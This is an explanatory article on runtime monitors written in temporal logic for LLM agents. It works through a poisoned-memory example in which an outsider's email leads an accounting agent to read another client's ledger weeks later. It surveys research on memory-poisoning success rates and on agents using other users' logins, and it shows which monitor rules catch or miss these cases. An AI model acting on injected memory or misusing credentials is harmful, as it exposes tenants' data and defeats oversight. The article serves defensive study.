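# Temporal logic monitors for safety rules that span an LLM agent's sessions

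## What are agent sessions, traces and runtime monitors?

Runtime verification means checking a program while it runs. A second program, called a monitor, reads a record of the first program's events one by one and reports when the record breaks a rule written in a formal language. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) described an early tool of this kind for NASA's software developers. Researchers now apply the technique to agents that run on large language models. These agents work in separate runs and can carry notes from one run to the next, so the two halves of a harmful sequence may occur weeks apart. The hard case for a monitor is a rule that spans several runs, such as "no memory entry later causes a read of another client's data".

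### Agents, sessions, memory and tenants

A large language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called the harness, lets it act. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, carries out each tool call the model writes, and returns the result to the model as text. This loop continues until the model stops calling tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such agents are already used in customer service and healthcare, and that some of their actions, such as unauthorized payments, are irreversible.

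A session is one bounded run of an agent, for one user or task. When it ends, the harness discards the agent's working context, which is the text the model could read during the run. Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to keep the books of two clients, Acme and Birch, and opens a new session for each piece of work. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, according to *Using agent memory*, each of those sessions would start with a fresh context by default, and any state the agent built up would be gone when the session ended.

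That would force the agent to relearn Acme's invoice format every Monday, so operators add persistent memory, which is text or records that the agent stores in one session and can load in a later one. In Anthropic's version, a memory store is a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as an ordinary directory, which it reads and writes with its usual file tools. A store holds at most 2,000 documents of up to 100 kB each. The service keeps every version of a document and records the session in which the agent made each write. Anthropic warns customers that if the agent processes untrusted input, an attacker's text can lead it to write malicious content into the store, which later sessions then read as trusted memory.

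Acme and Birch are tenants, meaning clients whose data a shared service must keep separate from other clients' data. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* defines isolation as the policies that ensure one tenant can't access another's resources, and describes a design in which the server behind the agent's tools obtains a separate credential for each tenant. Under that design, a session for Acme would have no credential for Birch's data. An operator may also have to set up an agent's tools and memory separately for each tenant, as AWS's *Agents meet multi-tenancy* notes. The accounting firm took a shortcut and gave its agent a single credential that is valid for both clients, because the partners sometimes want work that draws on both sets of books.

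### What a monitor reads

An event is one recorded step, such as a tool call, a memory write or the opening of a session, together with its data. A trace is the ordered sequence of events that a monitor receives. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) defines an event for agent systems as a tuple of identifier, source, kind, timestamp and data, and a trace as a finite sequence of these tuples in order of delivery.

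Commercial systems already keep logs from which traces can be built. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an append-only log of everything that happened in a session. The service stores this log outside the model's context, so old tool results remain in the log after the harness trims them from what the model reads. Each session has its own log (Anthropic uses the word "session" for the log itself), so building a trace across two sessions requires joining two logs.

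In Ferrando's definition, the monitor is a machine with a set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta$ that takes the current state and the next observation to a new state, and a function $\lambda$ that gives each state a verdict or marks it as having none yet. Suppose the firm forbids the agent to pay anyone unless a partner has approved a payment. Three states are enough: *unapproved*, *approved* and *violated*. The monitor starts in *unapproved*, and an approve event moves it to *approved*. A pay event in *unapproved* moves it to *violated*, where it stays. Every other event leaves the state unchanged. The firm can run the monitor online, while the agent works, or offline, over a stored log.

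Such a monitor judges recorded operations and has no access to the model's reasoning. If the model writes that a partner has approved the payment, that sentence is not evidence of approval, as Ferrando stresses; the approve event has to come from whatever system the partners use to approve things. Nor can a monitor recover what the record leaves out, and for this Ferrando gives an exact condition. Let $obs(\tau)$ be what the monitor receives of a trace $\tau$, and let $b(\tau)$ be the correct answer to the question about $\tau$. Exact answers from the observations are possible if and only if

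$$obs(\tau) = obs(\tau') \implies b(\tau) = b(\tau')$$

for all traces $\tau, \tau'$ that the system can produce. Strip the client's name from the events that open sessions, and a Birch session that reads Birch's ledger leaves the same record as an Acme session that reads it. No monitor, however clever, could then separate the two.

### Monitoring, testing and model checking

Testing and model checking are older ways of looking for broken rules. In testing, engineers run the system on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expect. In model checking, an algorithm examines every run allowed by a mathematical model of the system, usually one with finitely many states. A successful model check therefore covers all the behavior in the model, which testing and monitoring cannot do. But someone has to build the model, and it often has so many states that the algorithm runs out of memory,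 a problem called state explosion.

A model checker must decide whether *all* runs of a system lie within the set of permitted runs, while a monitor in runtime verification decides only whether the one trace it has received does. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, note that for nondeterministic finite automata, a standard way to represent such sets, the first problem is PSPACE-complete and the second is NLOGSPACE-complete, which makes it far easier. Monitoring also needs no model of the system, so it works on a black box. Havelund and Roşu acknowledged that engineers give up coverage for scalability, and that a tool that examines single traces can never prove a system correct. Unlike a test suite, a monitor can be left on after release, which Leucker and Schallhart call "testing forever".

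They also list situations that favor monitoring, which include components that have only a vague description and systems that depend heavily on an environment nobody can specify in advance. An LLM agent that reads incoming email fits both, because nobody can compactly describe which tool call the model will write after a given message or enumerate the messages it might receive.

One can still model-check such a system by treating the language model as an oracle that may choose any action at any moment. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentVerify, a system that embeds the model in a finite-state machine in this way. The accounting agent's credential opens both ledgers, so the checker would explore a run in which the agent reads Birch's ledger during an Acme session, and would report a violation. It would report the same violation for any other language model with that credential, however well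 behaved. This kind of model checking is good for examining the code around the model, but it reveals little about what the model will tend to do.

Long plans are also hard to verify. Dantas and colleagues consider plans of 5 to 30 actions tractable for current verifiers, but not plans of 50 to 500 or more. Of the 38 studies in their review, 15 check plans before execution, and most of those require the designer to define a finite workflow in advance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes whole-system static verification as "currently impractical" for pipelines that include a language model, and presents runtime verification as a complement to static methods.

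Existing agent monitors mostly check short stretches of behavior. Dantas and colleagues rate runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. The defenses that ship with tool-using agents are mostly rules about one call or one prompt, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). A rule about one call cannot refer to an event from three weeks earlier.

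### Four temporal operators

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for specifying when statements are true. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed using it to verify programs. Four of its operators matter most for rules about agents.

| Operator | When it is true | Tiny trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALWAYS p | p holds at every point, from now on. | *read, read, pay*: ALWAYS (not pay) is false, and the third event settles it. |
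| EVENTUALLY p | p holds now or at some later point. | *start, read, end*: at *start*, EVENTUALLY end is true. |
| ONCE p | p holds now or held at some earlier point. | *approve, read, pay*: at *pay*, ONCE approve is true. |
| p SINCE q | q held at some point, and p has held at every event after it, up to now. | *approve, revoke, pay*: at *pay*, (not revoke) SINCE approve is false. |

ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY refer to the future, and most papers write them as G and F. ONCE and SINCE refer to the past, and Havelund and Roşu call them "eventually in the past" and "strong since". The past operators suit a monitor because everything they refer to has already happened. A monitor can also evaluate them one event at a time, because ONCE p is true now exactly when p is true now or ONCE p was true at the previous event.

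The payment rule from above becomes

> ALWAYS (pay → ONCE approve)

or, in words, at every point, if the agent pays, a partner has approved by then. If partners can withdraw an approval, this formula is too weak, since the trace *approve, revoke, pay* satisfies it. The firm then needs

> ALWAYS (pay → ((not revoke) SINCE approve))

which the same trace breaks at its third event. Both formulas still treat all approvals alike, and an approval for one invoice would cover a payment on another. Tying the two together takes variables that range over data, which first-order formulas provide.

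### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport introduced a division of rules into two kinds in 1977. A safety property forbids some bad thing; a liveness property demands that some good thing happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas precise. The bad thing in a safety property must be irremediable, and there must be an identifiable point at which it occurs. Write $\sigma$ for an infinite trace and $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ events. A property $P$, understood as the set of traces that obey it, is a safety property if and only if

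$$\sigma \notin P \implies \exists i\;\forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

So every violation has a finite opening stretch that no continuation $\beta$ can repair. Such a stretch is a bad prefix. For liveness the condition runs the other way: every finite trace $\alpha$ must have some continuation that obeys the rule,

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

"No payment without approval" is a safety property, and *read, pay* is a bad prefix for it. "The agent eventually answers every client request" is a liveness property. A monitor can never correctly report a violation of it, because an answer could still arrive however long the client has waited.

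Many rules combine safety and liveness. For example, "A partner eventually signs off the accounts, and the agent files nothing before then" bans early filing, which is a safety property, and requires an eventual signature, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Even with a pure safety rule, a monitor has to be careful about good news. As long as the agent has made no unapproved payment, it would be misleading to call the rule satisfied, because the next event might break it. Leucker and Schallhart therefore use three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. (For some rules the verdict can stay inconclusive forever, which is the problem of monitorability.)

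### The accounting agent's eight events

Here is the accounting agent's trace over two sessions, s1 and s2.

1. start(s1, Acme): the firm opens a session for Acme.
2. fetch(email): the agent fetches an email from outside the firm.
3. write(m17, untrusted): the agent stores memory entry m17, and the harness marks it as of untrusted origin.
4. end(s1): the session closes.
5. start(s2, Acme): three weeks later, the firm opens another session for Acme.
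6. load(m17): the agent loads the entry.
7. read(Birch ledger): the agent reads Birch's ledger.
8. end(s2): the session closes.

In session s1, the agent reads some mail and saves a note, which is a normal use of memory. Nothing in the session touches Birch. In s2, the agent loads a note and opens a ledger. Its credential covers that ledger, so the server has no basis for refusing access.

An attentive reviewer would notice that the agent read Birch's ledger in a session for Acme, but that alone proves little. If the firm had asked for a report on both clients, the agent could properly have read both ledgers in that session, and events 5, 7 and 8 would look the same. A ban on all reads across clients would catch event 7, but it would also block the report.

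Event 3 makes the ledger read suspicious, because the note that the agent loaded just before the read comes from a session in which it had handled an outsider's email, and the note is marked as untrusted. A monitor that starts with s2 never receives event 3. It receives the load of m17, but in a system like Anthropic's this appears as an ordinary file operation, with no information about the note's origin unless the operator adds it. To connect the ledger read with the untrusted note, the monitor needs either that added mark or a trace of both sessions, together with a rule whose ONCE reaches back into s1.

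## How does a memory written in one session cause harm in a later one?

In the accounting agent's trace, the email arrives in s1, the ledger read happens in s2, and only memory entry m17 passes between them. Security researchers call this kind of attack memory poisoning. An outsider puts text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, and the text leads the agent to store an entry that benefits the outsider. The entry outlasts the session, and weeks later the agent loads it for an ordinary task and acts on it, with no further action by the outsider.

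This is a delayed form of prompt injection, in which a model treats data as an instruction. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares immediate and delayed injection with two kinds of cross-site scripting, an attack that runs an attacker's code in a website visitor's browser. Immediate injection resembles the reflected kind, in which the code arrives with one request and affects only that request, while delayed injection resembles the stored kind, in which the website saves the code and serves it to later visitors. AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 injection tests, measures only immediate injection because it covers one task at a time. Good results on it can be misleading, because *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents with low attack success rates within a single interaction were still vulnerable when the planted text could take effect in a later one.

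Newer benchmarks deliberately separate the sessions. In each of its 486 cases, *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) ends the session after the attack, discards the conversation and starts a new session with a harmless request. *MemHarmBench* (2026) uses a similar design to test four combinations of agent and model. Injected instructions that had stayed in memory redirected the agent's later decisions in 59% to 76% of eligible cases.

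### Storing, retrieving and using a false memory

Those percentages leave out the attacks that never got into memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage separately on six models. Their attacker controls a document that the user gives to the assistant, and wants the assistant to store an invented fact about the user. The attacker cannot access the memory store directly and takes no part in later conversations.

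The researchers tested 700 pairs of a document and an attacker's goal, and counted an injection as successful only if the stored memory matched the goal in meaning. For the later stages, they placed the successfully injected memories among harmless ones and opened new sessions without the document. Half of the new tasks were related to the injected memory. The table gives results for related tasks only, where the goal involved agent actions and a separate program managed the memory.

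| Model | False memory stored | Retrieved later, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

Models differ mostly in how often they store the false memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored it, but acted on it more than half the time once it was in context. From storage through to action, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. With unrelated tasks it succeeded in at most 5%, because the memory seldom came up and the models mostly ignored it when it did. A false memory works best when it resembles a preference or requirement that bears on the task, as a note about how to do Acme's books does when it is loaded in a session for those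 books.

These results come from a determined attacker who used an automated search to find effective wording. A simpler attack from earlier work got its memory stored in at most 5% of the same cases.

A model can also store an instruction but act on it only for some requests. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, found three models that never carried out a stored forwarding instruction when the user asked for a draft email (40 runs each), but did so in 5 to 20 of 20 runs when the user asked them to send one.

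### Memory that loads itself

An agent can write a memory without anyone telling it to remember something. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes into memory. The agent may obey an explicit instruction in the text it reads, or follow a standing policy in its system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions) to save whatever seems relevant. The harness may have the model summarize a long history when the context fills up or the session ends. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Under a standing policy, an agent can save a believable false statement about company practice that contains no command, so filters for suspicious instructions have little to detect.

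Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 attack cases of six types against two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. After each attack, they inspected the memory store. They then opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent's behavior reflected the stored entry.

HERMES stored the attacker's instruction in 66.67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25%. Stored instructions influenced the later session 64.70% of the time in HERMES and 17.40% of the time in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack, then averaging across types, gives an overall success rate of about 43% in HERMES and 5% in OpenClaw.

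Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in how much stored memories affect later sessions to how the two systems load memory. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the model sees each entry whatever the task. OpenClaw loads memory only when the model calls a search tool, so an entry that no search returns has no effect. The experiment doesn't isolate this difference, since the systems also differ in what they store and in their prompts, but it probably contributes.

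The two designs also give a monitor different events. In OpenClaw, the search is a tool call, so it can appear in the trace much as event 6 does. In HERMES, the harness does the loading, so a monitor that receives only tool calls gets no load event. If the harness does report its loads, it will report every entry in every session, and the condition "the agent loaded m17 earlier in this session" will be true for everything the agent does. A rule that relies on that condition alone would flag many harmless reads.

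### Memory that changes after every session

So far a memory entry has been a fixed piece of text. Many memory systems rewrite, merge and link their entries, and Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, therefore model memory as a state that changes whenever a session ends. Let $M_t$ be the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ the record of that session and $x_t$ the user's request. Then

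$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here $U$ stands for everything the memory system does with a finished session, and $\rho$ selects the context $c_t$ that the agent receives before the next session. If nothing else carries the attacker's text forward, a document from session 1 can affect session 30 only through the memory states $M_1$ to $M_{29}$, and $U$ may reword the memory entry at each step.

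The researchers ran the benchmark's 155 sequences of sessions with five memory systems. They appended the attack text to a single tool result, normally in the first session, and let ordinary work continue. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and all tasks from one domain, such as banking or travel, the attacker achieved their goal in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of sequences, depending on the memory system. After the researchers tuned the attack to each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

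Four of the five systems stored some form of the untuned attack in nearly every run, so most of the variation arose after the attack was stored. Graphiti, which represents memories as a graph of entities and their relations, kept the attack text word for word in one run that the researchers inspected. But its search returned only facts extracted from the graph, and these omitted the attack.

Letta, another of the five, keeps a "core memory" in the agent's context at all times. In sequences that mixed domains, the attack's effect faded in the other four systems, but in Letta it continued to affect about 15% of tasks even more than 30 sessions after the attack. That fits the pattern in HERMES. When the researchers filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the attack, Letta's rate dropped to zero, while the other four still showed some effect. The attack text probably no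 longer got into the core memory. Automatic loading keeps an entry influential only if the entry reaches the part of memory that is always loaded.

When an agent acts on a poisoned entry, the record of that session also goes into memory, and the memory system may create a new entry, or descendant, with the same instruction. In A-MEM, a system of linked notes, 63% of the retrievals that returned poisoned content under the tuned attack included a descendant, and 13% returned only descendants. A monitor that checks for m17 by name would miss that last group. To catch those, it would need the entries' lineage, the record of which earlier items each one came from.

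### Harm without an attacker

A memory can also cause harm when the user behind it is honest. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that serve several people from one shared memory or conversation history. In its example, a user asks a clinical database agent for last year's patient count and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the explanation. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets a wrong number with no sign of an error.

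The researchers wrote such conventions by hand and picked later tasks that the agent could solve correctly without them. They ran each task with and without the earlier exchange in the shared state. Including the exchange changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. Because they selected the tasks and used an older model, GPT-4o, these figures don't measure how often colleagues are misled by each other's notes in practice. But the paired runs are good evidence that the earlier exchange caused the error. A monitor can't make this comparison because it has only the run that happened.

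Credentials are a more direct danger. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled 763 logins from 99 simulated users in one memory. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes retrieved for the agent included somebody else's login, but the agents hardly ever used one. A DeepSeek model used somebody else's login in none of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in 3 of 60 with another.

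Next, So and colleagues set up a deliberately bad case by removing the user's own login for one app and presenting another person's login as the user's record. Each of seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 of them. Restoring the user's own login beside the wrong one nearly eliminated the misuse in the two models they tried. Naming each login's owner did the same in most models. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the agent loaded another client's data would therefore mostly report harmless events. Checking only whether the agent finished its task is no better, because 29 runs passed the official test even though the agent had used someone else's account.

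### Disclosed leaks between customers

In 2025, the project-management company Asana disclosed a bug in its agent tooling that could have exposed customers' data to users in other organizations, though it doesn't appear to have involved memory. The bug was in a server Asana released on May 1 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that Asana found the bug on June 4 and took the server offline. According to SANS's *NewsBites*, Asana kept it offline until June 17 and reset all connections to it.

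TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* describes the bug as "leaking data for a month", which goes further than the disclosure. Asana attributed the problem to its own code and ruled out an attack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another customer's information. The account describes no entry that an agent stored and later loaded. This was an ordinary access bug, and a rule that no single request from one organization may return another's data would cover it.

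*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a more closely related fault. In a test on May 30, 2026, an agent that had an entry's identifier could fetch that entry from another fleet (a separate group of agents), although the agent's trust level should have prevented this. The developers fixed this the next day. The fault exposed agent memory, but the cause was again a missing check on one request, and the test crossed a boundary between fleets, not tenants. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar fault, which ownership checks could block, in experiments with synthetic users where a search over pooled memory returned other users' entries.

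Dash and colleagues cite reports of memory poisoning in commercial products, including Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Pulipaka and colleagues took 25 attacks that had already worked in their experiments and tried them by hand on the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude. In each product, 24 of them planted the intended memory. The accounting agent's trace combines a poisoned memory with a read across tenants. The evidence for that combination is still indirect, because the experiments show its parts separately and the Asana disclosure concerns a different kind of failure.

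### The events a monitor needs

*MemSecBench* (2026) follows a poisoned memory through five stages: the agent writes it, it persists in the store, a later session recalls it, the agent adopts it as a basis for acting, and an outside service records the effect. The monitor can't observe adoption because it happens inside the model. The other four stages can leave records, and for the accounting agent the crucial records are the write (event 3), the load (event 6) and the ledger read (event 7).

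The monitor has to link these events by their identifiers. The name m17 links the write to the load, and the session identifier s2 links the load to the read. The start of s2 gives the client, Acme, and the read gives the ledger's owner, Birch. The printed trace omits the session identifier from events 6 and 7, which is harmless while only one session is open. If the firm runs sessions for Acme and Birch at the same time, the monitor can't determine which session made the read.

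The monitor also cannot assume that the events will be close together or in a convenient order. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that the load may come during a scheduled task, after a restart or in another agent's session, and recommends labels that stay with the stored item. Some memory managers process a conversation in the background, so the write of m17 might also reach the monitor late, after end(s1) or after s2 has begun. Its position in the trace may then point to the wrong session, so the write event has to name s1 as its source.

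## How is a cross-session rule written in temporal logic?

Rules about the accounting trace are easier to write if every event names its session. Events 3, 6 and 7 become write(s1, m17, untrusted), load(s2, m17) and read(s2, ledger, Birch), and start(s2, Acme) still gives the client for whom the firm opened session s2. In English, the firm's rule is that no memory entry may later cause a read of another client's data. Writing this rule as a formula requires deciding how to handle the word "cause". Four ways of handling it give four rules, R1 to R4, which forbid different things.

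### Why propositional logic is too weak

The payment rule ALWAYS (pay → ONCE approve) is written in propositional temporal logic, in which a basic statement such as *pay* is either true or false at each event. If the firm wrote its cross-session rule the same way, with statements such as *an Acme session has started* and *somebody reads Birch's ledger*, it couldn't tell from them which session read the ledger when a Birch session was open at the same time.

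The firm would need a separate statement for every session, such as *s2 reads Birch's ledger*, and a separate copy of the rule for every combination of session, memory entry and ordered pair of clients. With 1,000 sessions, 2,000 entries and two pairs (Acme reading Birch and Birch reading Acme), it would need 4 million copies, and none of them would cover session 1,001.

First-order temporal logic replaces these statements with predicates that take variables, so one formula covers every session, entry and client, including those that don't exist yet. However, monitoring such a formula requires more storage. Havelund and Peled note in *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* that a propositional monitor needs only a fixed amount of memory, while a first-order monitor has to handle a number of data values that may keep growing.

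Variables let the rule pay(i) → ONCE approve(i) require an approval for the same invoice i, which the propositional version could not express. They also determine whether a rule crosses sessions, so no special operator is needed. Two events in a formula that share the variable s must come from the same session, while an event with s and another with s′ may come from different sessions.

### Metric first-order temporal logic

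Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) also puts time limits on the temporal operators. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) presented a method for monitoring properties written in MFOTL, and agent systems have since begun to use the logic. *Maris* (2025) uses it for privacy policies in groups of cooperating agents. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS's policy language Dogwood defines its temporal operators as macros over a subset of MFOTL.

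An MFOTL trace is a sequence of small databases, each with a timestamp. The database $D_i$ at position $i$ lists, for each predicate, the rows of values for which it is true at that moment. In the accounting trace, $D_7$ contains the single row (s2, ledger, Birch) under *read*. The timestamps $T_i$ never decrease. Leaving aside arithmetic and counting, formulas have the grammar

$$\varphi ::= p(x_1,\dots,x_n) \mid x = y \mid x < y \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi\wedge\varphi \mid \varphi\vee\varphi \mid \exists x.\,\varphi \mid \text{PREVIOUS}_I\,\varphi \mid \text{NEXT}_I\,\varphi \mid \varphi\ \text{SINCE}_I\ \varphi \mid \varphi\ \text{UNTIL}_I\ \varphi$$

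where $I$ is an interval of permitted time differences. Whether a formula is true depends on the position $i$ and on an assignment $v$ of values to its variables. The definitions that matter here, as Zingg, Krstić and colleagues, in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*, give them, are:

$$v,i \models p(x_1,\dots,x_n) \iff (v(x_1),\dots,v(x_n)) \in D_i(p)$$

$$v,i \models \exists x.\,\varphi \iff v[x\mapsto a],\,i \models \varphi \ \text{ for some value } a$$

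$$v,i \models \text{PREVIOUS}_I\,\varphi \iff i>1,\ \ T_i-T_{i-1}\in I \ \text{ and }\ v,i-1\models\varphi$$

$$v,i \models \varphi\ \text{SINCE}_I\ \psi \iff \exists j\le i:\ T_i-T_j\in I,\ \ v,j\models\psi \ \text{ and }\ v,k\models\varphi \text{ for all } j<k\le i$$

NOT, AND and OR have their usual meanings, and NEXT and UNTIL are the future-time counterparts of PREVIOUS and SINCE. ONCE$_I$ ψ is shorthand for *true* SINCE$_I$ ψ. An operator without an interval has no time limit.

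Lima Graf, Krstić and Schneider, in *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types*, give a small example from a web server, where a client may open a secure page only if the same client logged in less than 600 seconds earlier under the same session number. Simplified, the rule is

> access(secure, c, id) → ONCE[0, 600) access(login, c, id)

In their log, client 123 logs in at second 113 and opens the secure page at seconds 115 and 800. The first visit is allowed, but the second breaks the rule because it comes 687 seconds after the login.

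Engineers usually give the monitor a formula that describes a violation of the rule. For payments, the formula is pay(i) ∧ ¬ONCE approve(i), where i is a free variable. At each position, the monitor returns a table of every value of i that makes the formula true. If the agent pays invoice 88 when a partner has approved only invoice 87, the table contains 88. The formula "fires" when the table isn't empty, and the firm can use the rows to find the invoices it needs to check.

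The table has to be finite, which rules out some formulas. On its own, ¬ONCE approve(i) is true of every possible invoice number except the few that a partner has approved. The MFOTL monitor VeriMon therefore accepts a negation only beside another condition that already supplies the values (Huerta y Munive, 2022, *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables*). Here, pay(i) supplies them. Caltech's *DejaVu* (2020) monitors formulas in first-order past-time logic, which has ONCE, SINCE, PREVIOUS and quantifiers but no future operators. It avoids the restriction by storing tables as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that can represent infinite sets.

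### R1: no reads across clients

The simplest rule ignores causes and forbids every read of another client's data. In violation form:

> cross(s, d, t, t′) := read(s, d, t′) ∧ ONCE start(s, t) ∧ t ≠ t′

The name *cross* is only an abbreviation for this condition: a session s opened for client t reads a document d that belongs to client t′. At event 7, the read sets s to s2, d to the ledger and t′ to Birch. ONCE start(s2, t) matches event 5, which sets t to Acme. Acme and Birch differ, so R1 fires.

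R1 uses no history from before s2. It looks at the past only to find the session's client, so if the harness wrote that client's name into every read event, an ordinary access rule could do the same check on a single event. A firm where no session ever has a good reason to read another client's data therefore doesn't need a monitor that spans sessions. The longer history matters only where some of these reads are legitimate. For example, the partners may ask for a report on both clients, and R1 fires on every such report.

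The partners could also name every client a job involves when they open the session, so that the trace contains both start(s2, Acme) and start(s2, Birch). R1 as written would still fire, because Acme satisfies ONCE start(s2, t) and differs from Birch. The right formula is then read(s, d, t′) ∧ ¬ONCE start(s, t′). It also needs only events from the current session, and it works well if somebody knows at the start which books the job will require.

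An older rule for keeping clients apart, the Chinese Wall policy, does use a long history. It bars a consultant who has seen one company's data from seeing a competitor's, and *Monitoring security policies with metric first-order temporal logic* (2010) expresses such policies in MFOTL. The rule makes no sense for an agent that is supposed to serve both Acme and Birch. If the firm treated its agent as the consultant and its clients as competitors, the agent would permanently lose access to Birch after its first day on Acme's books.

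### R2: no reads across clients after loading an untrusted entry

R2 adds a condition about memory, and forbids the read only if the session has already loaded an entry of untrusted origin:

> cross(s, d, t, t′) ∧ ∃m. ONCE (load(s, m) ∧ ∃s′. ONCE write(s′, m, untrusted))

At event 7 the first part is true, as before. The outer ONCE matches load(s2, m17) at event 6. The inner ONCE looks back from event 6 and matches write(s1, m17, untrusted) at event 3, three weeks earlier. R2 fires, because the variable s′ lets it match a write from s1. R2 needs a session identifier and a mark of origin, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* found neither in any of the three agent-security benchmarks it examined.

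The inner ONCE is nested inside the outer one so that the untrusted write must come before the load. If the two conditions stood side by side, as ONCE load(s, m) ∧ ONCE write(s′, m, untrusted), the formula would also fire when a session loads a harmless m17, another session then overwrites m17 with untrusted text, and the first session reads Birch's ledger, even though the agent in the first session never loaded the untrusted text.

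The opposite case still goes wrong. If a partner replaces the contents of m17 with a clean note before s2 loads it, R2 fires anyway, because an untrusted write did once happen. SINCE repairs this:

> load(s, m) ∧ ((¬∃s″. write(s″, m, trusted)) SINCE (∃s′. write(s′, m, untrusted)))

The entry now counts as untrusted only if no trusted write has followed the untrusted one. This is correct if each write replaces the whole entry. But if a write can just add a line, the poisoned text remains after the partner's edit and the repaired rule misses it. If the store keeps every version, the firm can avoid this problem by letting m stand for a version of an entry.

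R2 also depends on event 3 being in the trace. If the monitor starts with s2, or the write event is lost, the formula doesn't fire. The firm can instead treat any entry without a trusted write on record as suspect by replacing the inner condition with ¬∃s′. ONCE write(s′, m, trusted). *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses the same form for its bank transfer rule, transfer(p) ∧ ¬ONCE known_payee(p). The drawback is that every entry written before the log began also counts as suspect.

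Even with a complete log, R2 forbids some harmless reads. For example, an agent preparing a joint report might load m17 only for Acme's invoice format. In a system like HERMES, where every session loads every entry, the extra history has no benefit because one untrusted entry makes R2 fire on the same later reads as R1.

R2 also misses some harmful reads. It doesn't fire if the agent follows instructions in an email it fetched during s2, because no memory entry is involved. It also doesn't fire if an honest colleague's note, correctly marked as trusted, sends the agent to the wrong ledger.

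### R3: counting entries derived from untrusted ones

Suppose a third session, between s1 and s2, loads m17 and condenses it into a new entry, m18. The harness marks m18 as trusted because the agent wrote it without reading any outside document in that session. If s2 loads only m18, R2 doesn't fire, even though m18 still contains the attacker's instruction. The MemoryDojo experiments with A-MEM produced retrievals of this kind.

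Let the event derive(m17, m18) record that m18 came from m17. A formula for one step is easy to write:

> ∃m′. ONCE (derive(m′, m) ∧ ∃s′. ONCE write(s′, m′, untrusted))

A chain of two steps requires a second *derive* nested inside this one, and a chain of three requires a third. A store that rewrites its entries after every session can produce chains of any length, so no fixed number of nested conditions is enough. R3 requires the transitive closure of *derive*, the relation that connects two entries whenever a chain of steps leads from one to the other. First-order logic can't express transitive closure, and Zingg and colleagues conjecture that MFOTL can't either.

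One remedy is to allow rules that refer to themselves:

> tainted(m) := (∃s. write(s, m, untrusted)) ∨ PREVIOUS tainted(m) ∨ ∃m′. (PREVIOUS tainted(m′) ∧ derive(m′, m))

An entry is tainted if a session has just written it with an untrusted mark, if it was already tainted at the previous event, or if the agent has just derived it from an entry that was. R3 is then

> cross(s, d, t, t′) ∧ ∃m. ONCE (load(s, m) ∧ tainted(m))

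On the original eight events, the table for *tainted* is empty until event 3 and contains m17 from then on, so R3 and R2 both fire at event 7. In the longer trace, derive(m17, m18) adds m18 to the table, and R3 fires but R2 does not.

The rule has the same form as an example that Caltech gives for DejaVu, in which one thread may report data to another only if the second started the first, directly or through a chain of other threads. DejaVu accepts a recursive rule only if each reference to itself is under PREVIOUS. Each table then depends only on earlier tables, which prevents circular dependencies. Zingg and colleagues added recursion to VeriMon with a looser condition, which also allows other operators that refer strictly to the past, and used a proof assistant to prove the extended monitor correct. One of their examples closely resembles R3, with computers in place of memory entries.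 In that example, a computer is tainted if a chain of communication connects it to an outside address and every computer on the chain raised an intrusion alert within an hour of being contacted.

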